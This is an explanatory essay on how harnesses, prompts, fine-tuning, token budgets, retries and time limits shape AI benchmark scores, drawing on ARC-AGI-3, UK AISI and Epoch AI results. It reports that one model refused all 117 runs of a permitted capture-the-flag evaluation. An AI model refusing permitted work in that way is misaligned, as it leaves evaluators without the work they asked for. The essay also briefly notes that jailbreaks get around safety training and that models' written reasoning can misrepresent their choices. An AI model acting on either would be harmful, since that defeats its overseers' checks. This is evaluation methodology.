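The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 80 points when both use low effort. Within the Provider Adapter, effort changes the score by only about three points, although scores so close to 100% have little room to improve. The technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with its effort set to none in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Oddly, Astra did worse at low effort than at none in the Standard harness. Perhaps discarding private reasoning, as that harness does, matters less when the model does none, but ARC Prize doesn't test this.

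OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and turned on compaction. It also wrote only a sixth as many output tokens with the new settings. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It could still see a record of its moves with brief notes, but the oldest of these disappeared once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score for its own model, and the two scores don't separate the effects of the two settings. However, ARC Prize's own tests of Astra point the same way.

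OpenAI's explanation is that it both trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained. An experiment by May and colleagues makes this plausible, because they varied the training and the scaffold separately. They fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a task in which an agent inspects items and then picks the most valuable set under a weight limit. One copy learned from 1,000 example runs in which the agent's Python variables survived from turn to turn. The other learned from runs on the same 1,000 problems in which the variables disappeared after every turn. May and colleagues then tested both copies under both arrangements. With at most 25 tool calls per turn, the agents achieved these fractions of the best possible value:

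| | Tested with variables kept | Tested with variables erased |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with variables kept | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Trained with variables erased | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Each agent did better with the scaffold it had trained with, so neither scaffold was better for both. The agent that scored 0.07 averaged 681 inspections per run but reached only about 26 different items, because it kept losing its table and starting again. When May and colleagues allowed 80 calls per turn, it could rebuild the table within a single turn and scored 0.61, but it used more than four times as many tokens as the matched agent. These results come from a small model and 25 test problems. The prompts also told the agents which scaffold they were in, so the experiment measures the effect of changing the scaffold and the prompt together. Still, an evaluator who saw only the 0.07 could easily have concluded that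 the agent had never learned the task.

Under Harding and Sharadin's narrow definition of a model, both harnesses are test conditions, and neither of Astra's two figures is the model's own. They add that it makes sense to treat scaffolding as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every test. That might once have been a reason to count the Standard harness as part of the model, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

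The 99.9% is better evidence of whether Astra can work out these games. The adapter gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning and a shorter version of the conversation, not an outside solution. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, draws a similar line. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings open to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

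The 62.7% score comes from a harder test, in which Astra has to solve the games and also decide what to write down for later. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to do both. Someone whose software discards the model's reasoning should also expect results closer to this lower figure. One reservation about the higher figure is that ARC Prize can't see the reasoning the adapter preserves, so an outside evaluator can't check exactly what passes from one step to the next.

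Comparisons between models can mislead when their scores come from different harnesses. TNW reports that many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This is a company's claim about its own product, and applying Chollet's rule to it requires knowing what the harness tells the model. If the claim holds up under that rule, the gap between Opus 5 and Astra on the Standard harness has more to do with how well each model works with that harness than with whether it can solve the games.

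ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another for the combat rules, and a third to model the guards' patrols. ARC Prize says these results show what the model and its tools can do together, and can't be compared with the results of human testers, who had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is fair, but Astra worked out for itself what the programs had to do, since the harness supplied only a place to run them.

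### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

The Standard harness tests note-taking along with puzzle-solving. Asking a model a question about grammar also adds an extra demand, of the kind Hu and Frank studied, and Hu and Levy tested the effect on several tasks. For instance, after the words "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can check whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", or can ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

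Hu and Levy compared these methods on six models: three sizes of Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. One task used 395 pairs of sentences, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", to test whether models preferred the plausible ending. Others used 735 pairs in which only one sentence was grammatical. For each task, they read the probabilities directly and also tried three wordings of a question. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best result. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less its answers agreed with the probabilities. Models also did better when a question showed them both sentences than when they judged one on its own.

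A wrong answer to a question about language is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Hu and Levy name Katzir's paper among those that draw large conclusions from such answers. Hu and Levy's results are limited because the models are now old and the prompts included no examples and no step-by-step working. Outsiders also can't always run the same check on commercial models. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for its chat models, and two days before their paper was accepted, the company restricted access to another model's token probabilities.

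Even probabilities may understate what a model knows. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) tested three small models, each in a basic version and a chat version, by training a simple classifier to tell from their internal states whether a sentence was acceptable. On syntax, the average score was 97% with the classifier, 56.1% from asking the models, and between the two from reading probabilities. Guessing would give about 50%.

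But the classifier learned from labelled sentences, so it could be supplying some of the skill itself. To correct for this, He and colleagues gave each sentence a fixed set of random numbers in place of the model's internal state, and trained a classifier on those. If a classifier scores $P$ on the real states and $R$ on the random ones, the corrected score is

$$2(1-R)\,P$$

With $P=0.9$ and $R=0.6$, for example, the corrected score is 0.72. When the classifier does no better than chance on random numbers, the score doesn't change. The correction makes it less likely that a high score comes from the labels alone, but it doesn't show that the model *uses* the information in its internal states. He and colleagues treat the classifier's score as a measure of competence. That is reasonable if competence means having the information, but someone who wants a sentence checked can't benefit from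 information that no prompt gets the model to act on.

### From clearer wording to the answer

A prompt can also supply part of a skill, and how much depends on its contents. Suppose the ledger model is first given the 600 entries and the question "March is off. What happened?" The evaluator then tries seven additions to the prompt, each on its own, and afterwards uses the same prompt with April's ledger.

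| Addition to the prompt | What the model still has to do | Should the prompt help with April? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording: "One entry is wrong. Which one?" | Work out what kind of error it is and find it | Yes |
| Output format: "End with the entry number." | The same | Yes |
| General advice: "Work carefully and check your answer." | The same | Yes |
| Worked examples: three short ledgers with the duplicate marked | Recognise the kind of error and find a new case | Yes, if April has the same kind of error |
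| Hint: "It is one of Harlow Paper's 12 invoices." | Search 12 entries instead of 600 | No, unless the same supplier is involved |
| Algorithm: "Group the invoices by supplier and date, then look for amounts with two digits swapped." | Carry out the steps without slips | Yes, if April has the same kind of error |
| Answer: "It is entry 417." | Copy | No |

Clearer wording usually doesn't supply the capability being tested, but it can. If the evaluator writes "One invoice appears twice", the question is clearer, but the model no longer has to diagnose the problem. An evaluator who already knows the answer can give it away without noticing.

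The output format matters because the grader has to recognise the answer. Harding and Sharadin mention a case in which GPT-4 appeared to get worse at a coding task between updates. Chen and colleagues traced this to a superficial change in how the model laid out its code, which the grading didn't allow for. An instruction about layout could have restored the score without teaching GPT-4 to program. A required format can also make a task harder. The ledger model succeeded in only one of 20 runs when it had to reply immediately with just a number.

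General advice such as "check your answer" is harmless if it is really general. A prompt could instead include a tip that bookkeepers use, that swapping two digits always changes an amount by a multiple of nine. (For example, 4,752 and 4,572 differ by 180, or 20 times nine.) The tip is true of every ledger, so it will help with April as well, but it contains expertise that the model might not have come up with. A success that depends on the tip shows that the model can apply the rule to 600 entries.

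When a prompt includes worked examples, the evaluator should test what the model took from them. If the examples show duplicate ledger entries and the model finds duplicates in new ledgers of a different length and layout, it has at least recognised the kind of error. If it also finds an invoice entered under the wrong supplier, which none of the examples showed, the examples probably only made the task clear. But if it finds only duplicates like the ones in the examples, the examples may have supplied the method.

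Picking out one entry among 600 takes $\log_2 600 \approx 9.2$ bits of information. The hint narrows the choice to 12 candidates, which leaves about 3.6 bits, so the evaluator has supplied the other 5.6. The hint also makes lucky guesses much more likely. A model that picked at random from all 600 entries would have a 3% chance of being right at least once in 20 runs, but picking from 12 it would have an 82% chance. One success in 20 with the hint is therefore no evidence that the model can find errors.

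The algorithm leaves the model less to work out than the hint does, yet it will be more useful in April because it is a method, while the hint is a fact about one ledger. So checking whether success carries over to new cases isn't enough to tell whether a prompt revealed a capability or supplied it. With the algorithm in the prompt, the model may succeed on every new case by following the procedure and still be unable to devise it.

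Whether it matters that a prompt supplies the capability depends on who will write the prompt. A firm that has its own procedure for checking ledgers can paste it in, and only needs to know whether the model follows it accurately. A safety evaluator has to consider who else could have written the instructions. If only an expert could have, the result shows what experts can do with the model, and a novice using the same model may fail at the task.

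The evaluator can also change the hint, much as in the perturbation test. If the hint names the wrong supplier and the model picks one of that supplier's invoices, it was relying on the hint. Reading the model's working is a less reliable check. Hu and Levy cite a study by Turpin and colleagues in which models' written reasoning could misrepresent why they gave their answers, so a model might describe a search that didn't affect its choice. The evaluator can also give the same prompt to a much weaker model. If that model then succeeds just as often, the prompt is probably supplying most of what the task requires.

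### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is harder to judge because the help goes into the model's parameters, where nobody can read it. Harding and Sharadin argue that fine-tuning produces a new model because it differs from the original training only in degree. On their view, the new model's success is indirect evidence about the old one. They count that success as evidence that the old model already had the ability if fine-tuning took very little computing compared with the original training.

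Their main example is training a model on people's preferences so that it stops producing things like hate speech. They think this usually leaves the ability in place, because it involves few updates compared with the original training and common methods penalise large departures from the model's earlier behaviour. Further fine-tuning easily undoes the effect, even unintentionally, and jailbreaks get around it. The trained model attempts hate speech much less often, but probably succeeds as often as before when it does.

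A measurement by He and colleagues fits this picture. The chat versions of their models had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions. When asked about grammar, the chat versions did significantly better than the basic ones, but the classifier's scores from their internal states hardly differed. The tuning seems to have made the models better at reporting information they already had. On questions about meaning, such as whether a helmet or a cap can absorb shocks, it made little difference by either measure. These results may not hold for larger models and longer tasks, but comparing a model's answers and internal states before and after tuning is a good way to approach the question.

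Light training can also teach a model new behavior. May and colleagues trained two agents from the same model, each on its own 1,000 examples, and each came to rely on the arrangement in its examples. At least part of what each agent did afterwards must have come from those examples.

Harding and Sharadin set no threshold for how few examples count as evidence that the ability was already there. The number of examples is also a poor measure, because a complete run of an agent contains far more information than a yes-or-no label. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes the ledger model on ten ledgers, each labelled only "duplicate" or "no duplicate". If the ledgers and the training procedure are fixed, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to label them, so the training can produce at most 1,024 different models. If the correct labels produce a model that reliably spots duplicates in new ledgers, those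 labels have contributed no more than ten bits. That is far too little to specify a method, so most of the method must have been in the model already, or in the ledgers.

The last possibility needs checking, because the ledgers also contain information, and the model might learn something about their layout just from training on them. An evaluator can repeat the training with the labels shuffled. If the score rises as much as before, the correct labels didn't cause the improvement, and the training may only have got the model used to the material or the answer format. The evaluator should also report how many sets of examples she tried, since choosing the best of a thousand sets can add about ten more bits of information. By contrast, any one of ten full worked solutions of 500 words each could contain the whole method.

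As with prompts, testing on new cases can help show whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or supplied one. If a model fine-tuned to find duplicated invoices also gets better at finding misfiled ones, it has probably gained access to a broader skill it already had. If it gets better only at finding duplicates, it may have learned a trick for finding them, or it may already have had a narrow skill.

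The distinction between revealing a capability and supplying one matters less to a developer who is about to publish a model's parameters, because anyone will then be able to fine-tune the model. If fine-tuning on a few hundred easily collected examples makes it good at planning cyberattacks, the danger is the same whether the examples revealed the skill or taught it.

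## How much more can models do with more tokens and more attempts?

After an evaluator has chosen a prompt and a scaffold, a model may still score higher if it is allowed to work for longer or try again. In June 2026, UK AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues published a test of how much higher, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. The oldest of the six was Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and the newest was GPT-5.4, from March 2026. They also included UK AISI's earlier results on two hacking benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

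All six models worked in the same simple scaffold, which differed from usual practice in three ways. The token budgets were larger, in some cases hundreds of times larger. When a conversation reached 130,000 tokens, the software replaced its earlier turns with a summary written by the model. A model could also submit up to 999 answers in a run, while published tests usually accept one.

Each model made ten runs at every task. In five, it had oracle feedback, where the grader reported whether each answer was right (or, on one benchmark, how many points it had earned) and the model could try again. In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. To avoid endless loops, a second model read the submissions and ended the run if the last three or more were equivalent. Under both kinds of feedback, a run counted as solved if *any* of its answers was right.

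### Gains from a larger budget

The table compares the largest budget in common use with the one McFadyen and colleagues allowed. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because going to 10 million tokens is a much larger increase from 16,000 than from 7.3 million.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
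|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Replies to medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

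The last column suggests that a larger budget does help on TerminalBench, although McFadyen and colleagues group it with SWE-Bench Pro as a benchmark where the extra budget adds little. TerminalBench's gain is small because its budget rose by only 37%, and its scores were still climbing almost as steeply as those on FrontierMath. The 1.3 points probably understate the gain over published results, because TerminalBench limits time rather than tokens. The 7.3 million tokens are an estimate of what models use in the longest time allowed, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows only 15 minutes.

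The gains also varied widely between models. The average gain was 11.7 points on FrontierMath, with a spread of 11.0, and 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, with a spread of 10.4. The FrontierMath set used here has only 12 problems, so each one is worth 8.3 points.

To see whether a model's success curve had flattened by the end of the budget $B$, McFadyen and colleagues compared its score $y$ at the full budget with its score at half of it:

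$$g = \frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

A model that solved 60% of tasks by the halfway point and 63% by the end would have $g \approx 10$, meaning it was still gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counted as flat if $g$ was below 1.

On TerminalBench, all six curves were still rising at 10 million tokens. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks (hacking puzzles where success reveals a hidden string), the curves for all ten models tested were still rising even with up to 50 million tokens per run. On HealthBench, all six curves flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, no curve flattened before 64,000 tokens, but without feedback five of the six had flattened by 5 million.

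A model's progress can level off as it uses more tokens either because it is stuck or because it has little left to do. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, five models were given up to 100 million tokens each, and progress levelled off for the oldest and the newest. McFadyen and colleagues think the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed a high share of the steps.

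### How a fixed budget can hide progress

Suppose an older model solves 20% of a set of tasks with 100,000 tokens and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase, while a newer one starts at 25% and gains 15 points. At 100,000 tokens they are 5 points apart. At 10 million the older model solves 30% and the newer one 55%, so the gap is 25 points. An evaluator who kept the budget at 100,000 tokens every year would report the 5-point improvement and miss the much larger one at 10 million.

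These numbers are invented, but some benchmarks show the same pattern. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rose once the model began to solve tasks. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 possible pairs of models, and the trend was even stronger on the capture-the-flag tasks. On the other three benchmarks, the older model had the steeper curve about as often as the newer one. Newer models also tended to start solving tasks with fewer tokens, so some progress is visible even with a small budget.

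Newer models could improve on older ones in three ways. They might solve tasks that older models could not solve at all, which the researchers call reach. A task counts as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two separate runs. Newer models might also solve the tasks within their reach more often, or with fewer tokens. The estimates below compare the newest model with the oldest on a task of average difficulty.

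| Benchmark | Change in share of tasks within reach | Change in success rate on those tasks | Tokens written per solution, compared with the oldest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | +22 points | 25% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
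| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | 51% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 81% |

Newer models could solve harder tasks on every benchmark, but their token savings were less consistent. If they had only used fewer tokens to do the same tasks, older models would have caught up when given a large budget. Most of the improvement was in solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, which a small budget is most likely to hide.

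The evidence for this comes from six models on most benchmarks, and the largest effects appear on 12 FrontierMath problems. Those problems are public, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that the newer models may have seen them in training.

### One long run or many short ones

An evaluator can use 5 million tokens on a question in one long run or in ten short runs of 500,000 each. The model can build on what it has already found in a long run, while starting over in each short run helps if it would otherwise continue with a bad approach. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the results of both methods from the same data, counting the ten short runs as a success if any of them solved the task.

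| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |

An agent repairing software has to find the right files before it can change anything, and with ten runs it does this ten times. If the total number of tokens is small, each run may end before the agent gets to the repair. A question from Humanity's Last Exam needs no such preparation, so restarting uses few extra tokens, and the short runs start to outperform the single long run at a much smaller total.

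The comparison somewhat favors the short runs, because it matches the tokens allowed rather than the tokens used. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98% of runs stopped because the model kept repeating an answer, and 2% used up their budget. Ten short runs were therefore often compared with one "long" run that had stopped early after a short attempt.

HealthBench is also graded by another language model, whose scores are noisy. When McFadyen and colleagues compared them with those of two stronger graders, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that runs mostly from 0 to 1. Errors in both directions cancel out in an average, as they argue, but here a task counts as solved if the best of many scores passes 0.38, so one overly generous score can be enough. If every reply deserved 0.30 and the grader's errors were independent and followed a bell curve, a model would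 pass 37% of the time with one try and 99% of the time with ten. The errors aren't fully independent, so the real effect is smaller, but some of the 28-point gain may come from grading errors.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Summaries of old context are probably part of the reason, because they help a model keep a long run on course, with less need to start again, but McFadyen and colleagues didn't test the summaries separately.

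Separate runs with the same score can also solve different tasks. In the tests on 48 especially hard problems described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six in the company's web app and six in Epoch AI's own scaffold. Only four problems were solved in both, so the two runs together solved eight.

### When a larger budget buys little

In January 2026, government testers from several countries had found less benefit from large token budgets. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), they ran two open-source models, called E and F, on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks. They allowed 2.5 million tokens per run, doubled that in a second round, and used the records to work out how many runs would have succeeded under smaller limits.

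Both models had most of their successes early. On the easier set, InterCode, Model F passed 50% with 125,000 tokens, and gains slowed sharply after 150,000. On the harder set, Cybench, success rates stayed around 10% or lower. Seah and colleagues conclude that returns were diminishing before 1 million tokens on both sets, and that 5 million tokens brought almost no improvement over 2.5 million.

Model E reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the limit barely changed its success rate. The extra tokens may have helped so little because the model often repeated itself. In 55% of Model E's runs, it restated nearly the same reasoning from one turn to the next, and in 29% it made an identical tool call at least three times in a row. In one run it repeatedly said it was giving up but did not. Model F usually gave up long before the limit.

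Some failures may have been caused by the test environment rather than the models. An automated reading of the InterCode transcripts found problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, and missing applications in about as many. If a task needs a program that the agent can't install, more tokens or attempts won't raise the success rate.

These results are compatible with UK AISI's capture-the-flag curves, which came from different tasks and models and were still rising at 50 million tokens. Extra tokens don't help a model that keeps repeating itself, but they may be very useful to one that notices a dead end and tries something else. The fact that a budget was ample for one model is therefore poor evidence that it will be enough for the next.

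Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared models on attack and defence in *Beyond Success Rate*. They used Cybench to test attack and BOTS v1 to test defence, in which an agent searches a company's security logs to answer 31 questions about two past incidents. They capped most runs at $2.10 and calculated what each model would have scored if its runs had ended at $0.80.

| Model | Attack: $0.80 | Attack: full budget | Defence: $0.80 | Defence: full budget |
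|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps more reliably in attack than in defence, where choosing the right search matters more. Across models, higher spending didn't guarantee a better defence score. Opus 4.8 scored highest at one of the lowest costs, $28.80, while DeepSeek v4 Pro cost $71.82 and scored 77.8%. But GPT-5.5 gained more from its extra budget in defence than in attack. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each gained less on the benchmark where they had started higher, so part of the difference between attack and defence may come from how close each model already was to the maximum score.

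Their most direct test doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap on the defensive questions from $2.10 to $4.20. Its score went from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. But the runs with the higher cap cost less in total, $39.29 against $43.50. The model mostly stopped on its own before reaching the original cap, so the test provides little evidence of how it would do with twice the work. A separate limit of 250 messages also ended 14 of its 93 runs at the higher cap.

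Memory may flatten the defensive curves too, because a model that remembers an answer doesn't need a budget to find it. The incidents have been public since 2017, and when Kassianik and colleagues gave models only the questions, with no logs or tools, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused all 117 runs before using any tools, and more money would probably not have changed that.

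### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning can make answers worse as well as waste tokens. McFadyen and colleagues limited each call to 16,000 reasoning tokens because *Humanity's Last Exam* had reported that accuracy peaks there. They also cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) as evidence that longer runs can hurt performance.

The success curves can't show a model's answers getting worse, because a run keeps its credit after the first correct answer even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the runs in which models received no feedback, counting only the first or last answer. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good reply and then made it worse. This didn't happen on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct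 repair kept it. A user who takes the last answer would see the lower solve rate, although a small pilot suggested that another language model could often pick out the right answer from all the answers in a run.

Asking models to reason more had no clear benefit in the joint exercise. When the prompt included an instruction to reason through the problem, Model E's success rate on InterCode fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6%. But a statistical analysis of all the tests found no significant effect of the prompt.

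Long runs also fail more often because agents spend longer on harder tasks. Seah and colleagues found that failed runs typically took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones. An agent stops once it solves a puzzle, but on a hard puzzle it keeps going until it gives up or reaches a limit. To find out whether the extra work lowered accuracy, an evaluator has to give the same model the same tasks with different limits on run length and score its final answers.

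### What repeated attempts prove

For a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt ($p = 1\%$), the formula for repeated tries, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives a 99.996% chance of at least one success within the limit of 999 submissions ($k = 999$), if the attempts are independent. A program that checks each answer and stops at the first correct one will usually finish within a hundred attempts. Without the checker, the user has 999 answers, about ten of them right, and no way to tell which.

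Success after many checked attempts may be no better than chance, as with the random program UNIFORM. A program that picked entries at random from the 600-line ledger would find the faulty one within 999 checked picks 81% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam because a model could try each option until one was accepted. An evaluator who allows many attempts should work out what a guesser would score under the same rules.

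The checker must also be very accurate. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that their grader for Humanity's Last Exam accepted about one wrong answer in 2,000. If these errors were independent, the chance of accepting at least one wrong answer would be 0.5% after ten wrong answers, 4.9% after a hundred and 39% after 999. But the errors clustered on a few questions, so the risk is lower for most questions and higher for those few.

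An average success rate isn't enough to use the formula. Imagine two models that each solve 1% of 100 tasks on the first attempt. One has a 1% chance on every task, and the other always solves the same task and never solves the rest. After 999 checked attempts at each, the first model will have solved practically all 100 tasks and the second will still have solved one. The evaluator needs the chance $p_i$ for each task $i$, and the expected share of $N$ tasks solved is

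$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

In UK AISI's test, the model could see its earlier answers and either correct them or get stuck on them, so the test was not equivalent to 999 independent attempts. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, 90% of the gain from resubmitting came within three submissions. Reaching that share took three or four submissions on SWE-Bench Pro and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, it took five with oracle feedback and 14 without.

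Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether its answer was right, and 9.3 points without feedback. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether the model eventually succeeded. Even the gains without feedback depended on a checker, because the grader then searched the model's list of answers for a correct one.

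Whether to credit such a success to the model alone or to the model plus its checker depends on how the checker works. For Humanity's Last Exam, the grader has the answer key. Someone with a real question of that kind has no key, so the 25.2 points describe a combination that nobody will use, although they do show that the right answer was often among the model's first dozen. A program can test a software repair without an answer key, and developers often already have such a program. An attacker can also check his attempts by seeing whether he got into the system, but failed attempts may alert the defenders. McFadyen and colleagues similarly consider oracle feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof.

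### The Erdős problems

Mathematical proof is the clearest case of work that can be checked without an answer key. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tests models on 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. They get one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and four other models settled none.

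Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the scaffold. Across all attempts it settled five, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report how often each one succeeded:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
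| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Of these 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, or about 7%. But if Astra had a 7% chance on every problem, its chance of solving Problem 74 in all six attempts would be less than one in a million. It evidently could solve some problems nearly every time, some occasionally, and others rarely or never. The failures don't separate the last two groups well, because Astra had about three attempts at each of the 56 problems it never solved. If it could solve a problem one time in three, it would still fail all three attempts 30% of the time.

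In these cases the credit belongs mainly to Astra. Lean can reject a faulty proof, but it can't supply the idea for a good one, and random text would essentially never pass. Because Lean rejects the failed attempts, Epoch AI doesn't have to read them, and a single success is enough to show that Astra can produce the proof. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* uses "capable" in this sense when it describes three models as "capable of solving the problem at least some of the time".

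A single success is a much poorer guide to what another would cost. The successful attempt at Problem 548 cost $363, but that understates the cost of finding a proof, because most of the $220,000 went on failed attempts and nobody knew beforehand which problems were worth the money. The $220,000 also includes repeated solutions of Problems 74 and 126, so it overstates the cost of finding five proofs.

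The limit of $300 also decided which successes counted. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged for tokens at an older model's rates, which were about half the real ones. The runs that reached the limit had really cost $545 to $572. In another run, which ended before the software's limit, Astra disproved Problem 1, a problem from 1931 that Adamczewski and Bloom call probably the longest-standing open Erdős problem. That run cost $405 at the real prices, so they left it out of the official score. This was right for a comparison of models at $300, but the score would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether Astra could solve the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom add that their correction is imperfect, because Astra could check its remaining budget and saw about $140 left when it had really spent $300. It might have worked differently if it had seen the true figure.

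## How does a time limit change what an agent does?

Adamczewski and Bloom suspected that Astra might have worked differently if it had known how much money it had really spent. Agents may also change how they work in response to a deadline, so a time limit can change a score even when no run reaches the limit.

Suppose an evaluator tells the ledger agent that it has one hour. The agent may still be comparing invoices when the software stops it. It may choose a quick search that fits into an hour, when it would have searched more thoroughly with a whole day. Or it may announce after five minutes that the error can't be found, as it would have with a whole day. All three runs score zero. Extra time could help the agent that was stopped, and the agent that chose a quick search if it were told about the change, but not the agent that gave up.

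In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 long command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit, 79% of the unsuccessful runs were still going when time ran out. The rest stopped on their own or hit a software fault. More time would not necessarily have made the timed-out runs succeed. In the international joint exercise, Model E also reached its token limit in most of its failed runs on the harder tasks, but doubling the limit hardly helped.

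Planning around a time limit is hard to distinguish from giving up, because in both cases the agent stops with time left. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to change the limit the agent is told about and see whether the agent stops at a different point.

### Six models under eight time limits

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, varied the limit on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and locating a sequence of earthquakes. The full limits run from 4 to 18 hours, with a median of 8. An agent starts from a working but poor solution and can submit new versions as it goes. The grader scores the last version on hidden cases. If that version earns a raw score $r$, the baseline (usually the starting solution) earns $b$, and $c$ is an estimate of the best attainable score, the reported score is

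$$\max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{r-b}{c-b}\right)\right)$$

There is no pass mark, so the agent has to decide when its work is good enough.

Cole and colleagues ran six models on every task at the full time limit and at seven shorter ones, the shortest being 1/128 of the full limit. For an eight-hour task, that is under four minutes. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Share of the full limit | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
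|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 1/64 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1/32 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 1/16 | 14.3 | 9.5 | 21.1 | 17.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
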